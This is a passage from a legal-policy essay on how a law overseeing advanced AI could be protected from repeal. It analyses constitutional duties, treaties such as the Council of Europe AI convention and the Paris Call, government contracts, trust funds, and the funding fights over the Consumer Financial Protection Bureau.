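The first text is the weakest, because P depends on a regulator that the constitution would not create. A drafter could fix this by describing the forbidden models directly, but then the constitution would contain a technical standard. Prohibition shows how an ordinary majority can weaken such a standard by redefining it. Supporters who wanted to tighten it might need 38 states to ratify each change, which is an extreme case of the small steps that Gilbert warns about.

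A duty to legislate adapts best to new technology, and courts can give it more force than it appears to have. Washington's state constitution makes it the state's "paramount duty" to provide amply for schools. In 2012 the state Supreme Court held that the legislature was failing in this duty, and from August 2015 it fined the state $100,000 a day. The court did not accept that the legislature had done enough until 2018. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law regulate the use of technology on people and protect their brain activity. In 2023 its Supreme Court relied on that text to make a company delete a former senator's brain data, although the Chilean Congress had not yet passed a detailed law.

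Both courts had something concrete to assess, a school budget in one case and one man's data in the other. A judge deciding whether Congress had provided for *adequate* testing of AI models would have much less to base a decision on, and American federal judges rarely order Congress to pass laws. The duty would probably ensure that some AI law existed, but not that the law could stop a model's release.

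The second text fits the evidence best. Germany's reform of its court and Levinson's argument both support protecting the decision-making body rather than the content of its decisions, and Oldham's measure shows how such a body could keep the technical rules up to date. But the text in the table is too short to protect the body safely. It should also set the members' terms and forbid Congress to remove them early or add seats, because majorities changed these details in South Africa and Hungary.

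Appointments are the hardest part to draft. Confirmation by a bare majority of the Senate would leave the commission open to the hostile appointments described earlier. If confirmation requires two-thirds, 34 senators can block appointments until the commission has too few members to act or make findings. The drafter could adapt the German solution by requiring two-thirds but letting another body, such as a panel of senior judges, fill any seat that has been empty for six months.

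## Treaties

A treaty gives foreign governments a stake in a country's law, and those governments do not lose office when that country's legislative majority changes. Suppose the United States passed the example statute and then promised thirty other countries to keep P in force. A later Congress that repealed P would break that promise as well as change a policy.

In international law, a treaty binds a state whichever party governs it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a state from using its domestic law to justify a breach. In domestic law, a treaty's rank depends on the country's constitution, and in both the United States and Britain a later statute can override a treaty. Repealing an AI oversight law that a treaty requires could therefore be valid in American courts and still put the United States in breach.

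Breaching a treaty can be expensive. US law once required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained to the World Trade Organization, which in December 2015 allowed them to retaliate with tariffs on about $1 billion of trade a year. Congress repealed the labelling rule within two weeks. Congress could lawfully have kept the rule and accepted the tariffs, so the entrenchment was soft but effective. Most treaties carry no comparable penalty.

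### A later Act of Congress prevails

An 1882 Act charged shipowners fifty cents for every foreign passenger they brought to an American port. The agents of a Dutch ship paid the charge and sued for a refund, arguing in part that it violated treaties with friendly nations. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), the US Supreme Court doubted that it did, but held that the Act would prevail even if it did. Justice Miller wrote that enforcement of a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that made it, and that nothing made a treaty "irrepealable or unchangeable" as domestic law. He added that if either deserved more respect, it was the statute, because a statute needs the approval of the House as well as the president and the Senate, who make treaties without it.

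Four years later, sugar importers claimed that a treaty with the Dominican Republic entitled their sugar to the same duty-free treatment as Hawaiian sugar. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), the Court decided that the treaty did not cover special bargains like the one with Hawaii. It also held that if a treaty and a statute conflict, "the one last in date will control the other". *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* objects that this statement was unnecessary to the result, since the Court had found no conflict. The article traces the rule to *Head Money* and an 1870 case about Cherokee tobacco, and points out that both concerned disfavoured groups.

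In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld an Act that it conceded contravened "express stipulations" of two treaties with China. Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, visited China in 1887 with a certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back. The Court held that China could complain to the president, but that American judges could do nothing about the breach. The opinion is full of hostility to Chinese immigrants, which makes it an unattractive authority, but courts still follow the rule. *Treaty Overrides* lists five years between 1980 and 1997 in which the United States overrode its own tax treaties.

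Many treaties have no force in American courts. FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution* explains that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty is self-executing, meaning that its makers intended it to take effect directly. This rule decided the case of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to, and the International Court of Justice ruled that he and fifty other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their cases. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing the state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the memorandum bound those courts, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

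A self-executing treaty has some protection against careless repeal. In 1930 the US Coast Guard seized the *Mazel Tov*, a British ship carrying liquor, eleven and a half miles off Massachusetts. A tariff law passed that year allowed seizures up to twelve miles out, but a 1924 treaty with Britain set the limit at an hour's sailing from shore, about ten miles for this ship. The Supreme Court ruled for the captain in *Cook v. United States* (1933) because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the treaty.

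If a self-executing treaty contained P, it would therefore work much like E, the express-repeal clause considered earlier. An Act that repealed only the statute might leave the treaty's ban in force, but Congress could end the ban by adding a sentence that named the treaty. The treaty also could not replace the whole statute, because only Congress can appropriate money for a regulator and American lawyers generally think a treaty cannot create a crime by itself.

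A treaty is a strange way to entrench anything because it is harder to make than to override, the opposite of a law that a bare majority has protected with R*. The Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend, while an ordinary Act can override it. A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by asking both houses to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation, as presidents usually do with trade deals, but in domestic law that agreement ranks no higher than the example statute.

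### Britain and the European Communities Act

British ministers make treaties in the name of the Crown. If a treaty could change the law by itself, ministers could legislate without Parliament, so courts don't treat it as domestic law until an Act gives it effect. The next Parliament can repeal or contradict that Act. In September 2020 the government introduced a bill that would have let ministers override parts of the agreement under which Britain had just left the European Union. The Northern Ireland secretary told MPs that this would break international law "in a very specific and limited way". Under domestic law, Parliament could still pass the bill. The Commons passed it, but the Lords removed the clauses that would have broken the agreement, and ministers gave them up in December after reaching an understanding with the EU.

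Membership of the European Union had been a much stronger arrangement. The European Communities Act 1972 gave European law direct effect in Britain, and section 2(4) made other Acts, "passed or to be passed", take effect subject to European law. The words "to be passed" extended this rule to future Acts. Property owners facing slum clearance in the 1930s had claimed that section 7 of the 1919 Act also applied to future Acts.

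The test came in a case about fishing boats. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 limited the register of British fishing vessels to boats that were mostly British-owned, because Spanish companies had been using British-registered boats to fish the British quota. Several of the companies, including Factortame, sued under European law. The House of Lords first held that English courts had no power to suspend an Act of Parliament while the case continued. In June 1990 the European Court of Justice ruled that a national court must set aside any national rule that stops it from protecting European rights. The following month the Lords ordered ministers not to enforce the restrictions against the companies. The 1972 Act had prevailed over the later 1988 Act. The government eventually paid the companies £55 million.

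Lawyers still disagree about what happened in *Factortame*. Lord Bridge wrote that Parliament had voluntarily accepted any limit on its sovereignty in 1972. Wade had argued that only the judges could change which laws they obey. He thought the judges had now done so, and that the Parliament of 1972 had bound the Parliament of 1988. On a more cautious reading, the judges assumed Parliament had meant to respect its treaty obligations in 1988. Lord Denning had said in 1979 that the courts would have to follow an Act that deliberately and expressly repudiated the treaty. No Parliament tried this while Britain was a member, so *Factortame* does not prove that a simple majority was legally unable to do it.

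Parliament ended the arrangement by taking Britain out of the union. In the referendum of June 2016, 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave. Parliament authorised ministers to give notice in 2017 and legislated in 2018 to repeal the 1972 Act, and Britain left on 31 January 2020, after 47 years. European law already in force kept its priority over older British statutes until the end of 2023.

For most of those 47 years, the 1972 Act gave European rules better protection than R* could give P. A company that spotted a conflict between a British rule and a European one could ask an ordinary court to set the British rule aside, without needing any votes in Parliament. A government that disliked one European rule couldn't easily drop it alone. It had to persuade the other members to change the rule, accept the penalties for breaking it, or leave the union and lose the trading rights that came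 with membership. But once a majority in Parliament was willing to give up those rights, it needed only ordinary Acts to leave.

A country would not automatically lose as much by leaving an AI treaty. If the treaty covered only the release of models, a government angry about one finding could leave and lose little. To get closer to the European result, the drafters would have to include something members would hate to lose, such as access to one another's markets or to advanced chips, and let private parties enforce the rules in national courts.

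### How governments leave treaties

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from a set of about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. He concluded that withdrawal is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice. Many treaties allow it after a notice period, and Helfer argues that this option can make governments willing to accept more demanding terms. Governments have recently withdrawn from some treaties that once looked secure.

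| Treaty | Notice | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Mine Ban Convention | Six months, or longer if the state is at war | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland and Poland in early 2026 |
| Energy Charter Treaty | One year, then 20 years' protection for existing investments | Italy left in 2016 |

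The mine ban is a worrying precedent for AI oversight. The five countries had given up a weapon, then changed their minds when Russia, which had never joined the ban, became more threatening. Other governments could cite a rival's AI models as a reason to leave an AI oversight treaty.

Drafters can make a treaty's obligations outlast a state's withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty does this, and in 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay a British oil company about €190 million over a refused drilling permit, six years after Italy had left. Another panel annulled the award in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly require states to keep admitting inspectors for years after giving notice of withdrawal. A treaty can also give states no right to withdraw. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, the UN replied that it could not leave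 without the consent of every other member. North Korea remains legally bound, but this has done little for its people.

In the United States, the president can usually give notice of withdrawal from a treaty without Congress's approval. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Carter decided to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without agreeing on a reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Powell thought the case came too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed the president.

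Congress took a position on NATO in December 2023. Section 1250A of its annual defence Act forbids the president to leave the alliance unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an Act allowing withdrawal. This answers Powell's objection, but not that of the other four justices. A president might also ignore the section. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights, without waiting the 120 days that a statute required, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional.

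If the United States joined an AI treaty, a similar section would be worth including in the AI law because it would give opponents of a sudden withdrawal an argument to make in court. A later Congress could still authorise withdrawal or repeal the section by ordinary legislation.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a framework convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Members must make sure that public bodies and their contractors use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also:

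- assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
- provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated;
- name an independent body to oversee compliance;
- consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Members must address the risks from private companies, but may choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, the EU will do so through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

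By late October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member countries. Once it is in force, any party can leave at any time on about three months' notice.

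Even if the United States ratified the convention, repealing the example statute might not breach it. No article requires a government to block the release of a dangerous model, and Congress could replace P with a voluntary code and call the code an appropriate measure. The convention's duty to keep an independent oversight body is more useful, but that body would check whether the country was meeting its human rights commitments and might never test a frontier model.

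### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The declaration comes much closer to the example statute's subject. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut their models down, even during training, and to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

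The declaration is not legally binding. It does not provide for ratification, penalties or a body to settle disputes, and it has no withdrawal clause because a government can just stop complying. The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and invited more to join. A day later, the Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitted Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

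Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So far he has only asked governments to start talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

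### If the United States or China stayed out

A treaty that the United States had not joined would place no legal limit on Congress's power to repeal P. It could still affect American developers, since member countries could refuse to let them sell untested models there. A developer that wanted customers in those countries might keep paying for tests after repeal. But it could release a model in the United States first, and if it published the model's weights (the files that let anyone run a copy), foreign bans would be hard to enforce.

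Members could also put pressure on non-members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. The Netherlands and Japan, both on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, make machines that advanced chip factories need. A binding treaty that limited exports to non-members would give the United States or China a reason to join, though it would also risk retaliation. The Paris Call contains no such limits.

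If the United States joined and China did not, the treaty would mean that repealing P did more damage to relations with allies. It would also give the law's opponents their best argument, that American developers had to wait for a regulator's approval while Chinese ones did not. Guterres made a related point in September, warning that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

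Countries have loosened or left arms control treaties before, partly because other countries were not bound by them. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but an "escalator" clause let members exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to sign and would not disclose what it was building. In 1938 the three members raised the limit to 45,000 tons. When the United States left a 1987 treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, it blamed Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

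An AI treaty without China would probably need an escalator clause to get through the Senate. The drafters could apply the clause only to limits on releasing models. A Chinese advance would then suspend those limits but leave in place the duties to test models and report accidents. Those duties are easier to defend when a rival stays out, because a government benefits from knowing what its own country's models can do. But with the limits suspended, the treaty would no longer protect the regulator's power to stop a release, which is the main purpose of P.

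## Contracts, trust funds and dedicated revenue

A legislature can usually repeal a statute without paying anyone, but a government that breaks a contract may owe damages. A majority that wants a policy to last can therefore also promise it by contract to a private party, who can sue if a later government breaks the promise.

### Land, lotteries and safety rules

In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres of western land to four companies for $500,000, less than two cents an acre. Nearly every member who voted for the sale stood to gain from it. The voters replaced most of them, and in 1796 the new legislature cancelled the sale. By then the companies had sold some of the land, and in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could not take it back from the new buyers.

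In *Fletcher*, Chief Justice Marshall accepted that a legislature can repeal any general law an earlier one passed, but he thought a sale was different because the buyers had acquired rights that a repeal could not undo. He also relied on the clause of the Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts. In *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*, Eule finds no evidence that the framers meant this clause to cover a state's own contracts, but Marshall thought it was enough that the wording did not exclude them. Roger Taney, a US attorney general who later succeeded Marshall, objected that legislators cannot bind a state by contract beyond the authority their voters gave them. The case supports his worry, since Georgians had elected a new legislature largely to undo the sale.

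The Court later set a limit. In 1867 Mississippi gave a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, in return for $5,000 and a yearly tax. The state then adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and in 1870 the legislature made running one a crime. The company's managers argued that the ban broke the state's contract. They lost in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), where the Court held that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals".

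P, the example statute's ban on releasing dangerous models, is the kind of safety rule *Stone* covers, so a state could not sign a contract giving up its power to regulate AI. It probably could not promise to keep P in force either. In *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, the law professor Christopher Serkin points out that committing a government to any particular set of rules amounts to passing an unrepealable law.

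### Paying for a change in the law

A government can still promise to pay if the rules change. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators could not afford to close every failing savings bank, so they asked healthier ones to take them over. Glendale Federal absorbed a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. In return, regulators let Glendale count the shortfall as an asset and write it off over forty years, so that it still met the minimum capital requirement. Congress ended this treatment in 1989. Glendale then fell below the minimum and had to raise more capital from investors. Regulators seized two other banks that had made similar deals, one owned by a company called Winstar.

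The Supreme Court ruled for the banks by seven votes to two in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Congress was free to change the capital rules, and the new rules applied to all three banks. But the regulators had promised that the government would bear the cost of such a change, so it owed them damages. A court eventually awarded Glendale about $381 million.

The Contracts Clause, which protected the buyers in *Fletcher*, does not apply to Congress, so *Winstar* rests mainly on ordinary contract law. The decision creates a form of soft entrenchment, because a simple majority can still change the policy if it is willing to pay damages. Congress might avoid paying by withdrawing its consent to be sued, but people would then be less willing to rely on its next promise.

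Serkin shows that local governments routinely use private law to bind their successors. Since the late 1970s, California and other states have let them bargain away some of their zoning power in agreements with developers. A council can also sell a conservation easement over public land, which gives the buyer a right to stop later councils from building there. Successors can escape these commitments by breaking a contract and paying damages, or by using eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for compensation. Serkin worries that governments have become better at binding their successors while states have restricted eminent domain.

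He uses "entrenchment" more broadly than most lawyers, to cover anything that limits a later government's choices, even planting a tree where a street lamp might go. His most extreme example of laws that could in theory be changed comes from the ancient Greek city of Locri, where anyone who proposed a new law had to wear a noose and was hanged if the vote failed. The Locrians reportedly changed one law in two hundred years.

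### Promises to bondholders

Bond buyers are useful defenders of a promise because they have money at stake and can afford lawyers. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised buyers of bridge and tunnel bonds that they would not fund railways with the tolls that secured the bonds. Both states repealed the promise in 1974 to improve public transport. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the repeal violated the bondholders' contract, although Eule notes that there was no evidence the bonds had lost value. The Court reasoned that a state can bind itself with financial promises but cannot contract away its police power. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that politicians could use such contracts to keep their policies in place after voters had removed them from office.

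Connecticut has tried to use this protection for its whole budget. A 2017 law requires the state treasurer to promise bond buyers that, for up to ten years, the state will not change its obligation to follow a spending cap and other budget limits. The legislature renewed this "bond lock" in 2023. It can waive the limits only if the governor declares an emergency and three-fifths of the members of each house agree, and then only for the current financial year. Senator John Fonfara, who backed the law, said in a speech quoted by Alex Knopp, a former state legislator, that the promise would "bind future Legislatures".

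Knopp thinks the bond lock is unconstitutional. He argues that it gives legislative power to private investors, so that an outsider who owns a single bond could challenge a budget that millions of voters could not. He also argues that the state could cancel the promise while still paying bondholders in full. He relies on the *United States Trust* test, which allows a state to impair its own contract if this is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose.

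The bondholders in 1977 won without showing a loss, which weakens the last point. But they had a closer connection to the promise they were enforcing, because the tolls secured their particular bonds. A cap on Connecticut's general spending affects its bondholders only by making the state a safer borrower. No court seems to have ruled on the bond lock.

An AI law could copy the toll bonds. Suppose a state borrows $300 million to build a testing centre and pledges the fees that developers must pay for tests. It also promises the bondholders that it will keep the testing requirement until they are repaid. Repealing the requirement would remove their source of repayment, so they would have a reason to sue and a fairly strong claim. But a hostile legislature could repay the bonds early and owe the bondholders nothing more. The promise could therefore add at most $300 million to the price of repeal,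 and less each year as the state paid off the debt.

### Who would sue to protect AI oversight

In all these cases, the people who sued wanted the promised benefit for themselves. AI oversight mainly benefits members of the public, who are not parties to any contract. A drafter would have to make the promise to someone else who could enforce it.

| Contract | Who could sue | Whom they would sue | Likely result |
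|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises to compensate a developer if AI rules get stricter | The developer | The government | Damages |
| The government hires a laboratory to test models for ten years | The laboratory | The government | Damages, but no more tests |
| A developer promises the government to submit its models for testing | The government | The developer | Perhaps an order to allow tests, unless a later government waives the promise |
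| A developer promises a university to admit its inspectors, in return for public land | The university | The developer | Perhaps an order to admit them |

The agreement with the university would protect oversight best, because a change of government would not change who holds the right to sue. A state could arrange it when leasing land for a data centre, but it would then cover only developers that wanted the land. A later state legislature that simply cancelled the university's right would risk violating the contract clause, though Congress could override the agreement. The laboratory's contract is weaker than it looks, because the federal government can usually terminate its contracts for convenience, and the contractor then cannot recover the profits it expected.

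The compensation agreement is the closest to *Winstar*, and it would help opponents of oversight. A Congress that had repealed P could authorise ten-year agreements to compensate developers for any delay caused by new safety rules. If five developers each stood to lose $2 billion from a delay, restoring P could cost the government up to $10 billion. Contracts are therefore likely to be more useful to developers, who have something definite to lose, than to the public.

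### What a federal trust fund is

In a private trust, a trustee manages property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. A US federal trust fund is a government budget account that Congress has labelled a trust fund and to which it has usually assigned a particular tax. Congress decides what goes in and what comes out, and can change either by passing another law. When a fund takes in more than it spends, the Treasury borrows the surplus and credits the fund with government bonds.

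Social Security, the public pension system, has the best-known trust fund. Workers and employers have paid a dedicated payroll tax since 1937. When the public administration expert Luther Gulick criticised this tax in 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt replied that its purpose was political. He said contributions gave workers "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, so "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

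Roosevelt was wrong about the legal right. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the system for 19 years and retired in 1955 on $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension under a 1954 law. He sued, and in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. The majority held that workers have no property right in future benefits, noting that the 1935 Act reserved to Congress the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it. Justice Black wrote in dissent that the government had taken something Nestor had paid for.

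The political claim has been much stronger. When the main fund nearly ran out of money in 1983, Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but the first increase took effect only in 2000, and the last groups of workers reached the new age more than twenty years later. Congress could legally have cut pensions at once, but it gave most of the people affected decades of notice.

### Why some funds held

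The political scientist Eric Patashnik compared several of these funds in *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000). He found the commitments more durable when the people who paid the special tax also expected to benefit from the spending, because they could complain that the government had broken a bargain. Social Security fits this pattern, and so does the highway fund, since drivers pay fuel taxes and use the roads.

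Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, does not fit this pattern. Congress created it in 1980 and funded it with taxes on crude oil and chemicals, later adding a tax on large companies' profits. The companies that paid saw little benefit, and many also faced lawsuits over cleanup costs at particular sites. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. By 2003 the programme had spent the money they raised, and afterwards it depended mostly on general revenue. Cleanups slowed, partly because the remaining sites were harder to clean up. Congress brought back the chemical tax in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

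The Superfund taxes had a sunset clause, and for a quarter of a century after they expired, their supporters could not win the vote to renew them. The chemical tax will lapse again at the end of 2031 unless Congress acts. A fee for AI oversight should therefore have no sunset clause.

A fund can also keep its revenue and fail to achieve its purpose. From 1983, electricity companies paid a fee on nuclear power, and in return the government signed contracts to start taking their radioactive waste by 1998. The government has never opened a permanent site. In 2013 a court told the energy department to stop charging the fee, when the fund held about $30 billion. The companies sued for breach of contract and have won more than $10 billion, but most of the waste is still at the power stations. Enforceable contracts and a full fund did not make Congress choose a site it did not want.

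AI oversight resembles Superfund more than Social Security. A few developers would pay for it, and no voter would get a monthly payment from it. Calling the regulator's account a trust fund would probably not create much loyalty among voters.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

An agency with permanent funding keeps its money until both houses pass a law to take it away, while one that depends on yearly appropriations needs Congress to act every year. Permanent funding is therefore a form of soft entrenchment that works by changing what happens when Congress does nothing.

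Congress gave this protection to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010 to supervise lending and other financial services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" and requests it from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which must pay the amount requested, up to a cap. Congress originally set the cap at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or $597.6 million for 2013, and it rises with an index of employment costs. The bureau can keep unspent money, and the law bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

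Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under "Appropriations made by Law". The Supreme Court rejected their argument in 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes. Congress does not have to pass a new one each year. The ruling upheld the funding but left Congress free to change it.

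In the 2025 reconciliation law, Congress cut the 12 per cent to 6.5, which lowered that year's cap from $823 million to $446 million. The Senate Banking Committee had first proposed zero, but the parliamentarian advised that this would break the Byrd rule. Permanent funding thus helped the bureau survive a Congress that wanted to abolish it, but the bureau lost almost half its maximum budget.

The more serious threat came from the bureau's own leadership. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director and later put Russell Vought, the White House budget chief, in charge. Vought stopped requesting money, called the bureau's reserves "excessive" and ran them down from $350 million in April to $115 million in September. Congress had let the bureau build up reserves to protect its independence, but a hostile director could cite them as a reason not to request funding.

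In November 2025 the Justice Department also made a legal argument. Under the statute, the money comes from the central bank's "combined earnings". The department argued that this meant profits, and the central bank had been losing money since 2022. In December a federal judge called the theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, Fortune (2025) reported, and Vought had to resume his requests. Two more judges have since rejected it. The latest, in Oregon in September 2026, held that the director has a duty to request funds and that "earnings" means revenue before expenses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. The argument may matter less now because the central bank has returned to profit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

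Court orders have kept the bureau open against its leadership's wishes. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) asked for $51.7 million in July, writing that he did so to comply with an injunction and that the bureau needed much less. His three requests for the 2026 financial year total $272.5 million, about 58 per cent of the reduced cap. The bureau had 1,758 employees in 2024 and 1,174 by March 2026. In *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, Berry (2026) reported in June that an appeals court had blocked a plan to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the workforce.

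The next director will decide whether to pursue the layoffs. A Senate committee approved Brian Johnson, a bank executive, for the post by 13 votes to 11 (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). In early December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*, 2026).

Both parties want to settle the matter by statute. House Republicans agree that administrative cuts are not enough, because a later director could reverse them (Berry 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*). Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have a bill to restore the bureau's funding and "lock in" the amount (Berry 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Under the last-in-time rule, a later majority could still change that amount.

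### A fee-funded AI regulator

Most other federal financial regulators get their funding from fees on the firms they supervise. The example statute could fund its regulator the same way with a clause, F: "Every developer of an advanced AI model shall pay the regulator a yearly fee, which the regulator may spend on carrying out this Act without further appropriation."

Suppose ten developers each pay the regulator $20 million a year. The regulator spends $180 million of this $200 million and has built up a reserve of $90 million. A hostile government could stop the money at six points.

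| Point | How to cut it off | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the fee | Redefine "advanced AI model" so that few developers qualify | Congress |
| The amount | Lower the fee; a cut in the same proportion as the CFPB's would leave about $108 million | Congress, perhaps through reconciliation |
| Collection | Send no bills | The head of the regulator |
| Permission to spend | Require a yearly appropriation, then approve less than the fees bring in | Congress |
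| The reserve | Transfer it to the Treasury | Congress |
| Spending | Leave posts empty and models untested | The head of the regulator |

Requiring the regulator to get permission every year to spend its fee revenue would do lasting damage, even if Congress left the fee alone. Opponents normally need 60 senators to take the regulator's money away, but after this change its supporters would need 60 every year to release it. Congress put the patent office in this position for two decades and diverted roughly $1 billion of the fees inventors paid.

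If the fees stopped, the reserve would fund the regulator for six months. That might be long enough to get a court order, but not to wait for an election.

Collection and spending are the weakest points, because the head of the regulator can stop either without a vote in Congress. A statute can protect collection fairly well by fixing the fee, raising it with inflation and making it due on a set date whether or not anyone sends a bill. It could also give someone outside the federal government a reason and a right to sue. The states that sued Vought relied on their legal entitlement to the bureau's data about consumer complaints, and an AI law could similarly entitle states to the regulator's test results. Spending is harder to protect, since a judge can order an official to collect a fee but can hardly supervise how well the staff test a model.

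Patashnik's finding also suggests changing P itself. P blocks only models that the regulator has found dangerous, so the developers who pay the fee would gain if Congress underfunded the regulator. Suppose P instead read: "No developer may release an advanced AI model until the regulator has found it acceptably safe." Underfunding the regulator would then cause long delays, and developers would have a reason to defend its budget for as long as the rule lasted.

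Drug regulation works this way. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to speed up the reviews, and Congress has renewed the fees every five years with the industry's support. The companies also negotiate the agency's performance targets at each renewal, which gives them influence over their own regulator. AI developers would want the same influence, and they would mostly use it to ask for faster approvals. They would also have a stronger motive to abolish P, because it would now delay every advanced model, not just the dangerous ones.

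## Agencies, beneficiaries and how long ordinary laws last

The drug companies' support for the fees they pay is an example of functional entrenchment, which protects a policy without formally barring its repeal. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes three ways to entrench a policy functionally.

A majority can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply reduced the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which usually support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The party's leader in the state senate said that without union money President Obama would have a harder time getting elected.

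A majority can also change the political community by adding friendly voters or excluding hostile ones. In 1889 Congress admitted Dakota Territory as two states, and the Republicans who dominated both gained four senators instead of two. Or the majority can move decisions to a body its opponents will find harder to influence, such as an agency, a court or an international organisation.

Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants strict climate regulation but expects to lose power soon. It could try a constitutional amendment, an unrepealable statute or new election rules that favour its candidates. It could also create tradeable emissions permits, drive polluting industries abroad so that they no longer take part in American politics, or give wide powers to a sympathetic environmental agency.

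The permits give companies a financial stake in keeping the law. Suppose the government issues 100 million permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, and they sell for $30 each. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply can sell the permits it doesn't need. Together the permits are worth $3 billion, which their owners would lose if Congress repealed the law.

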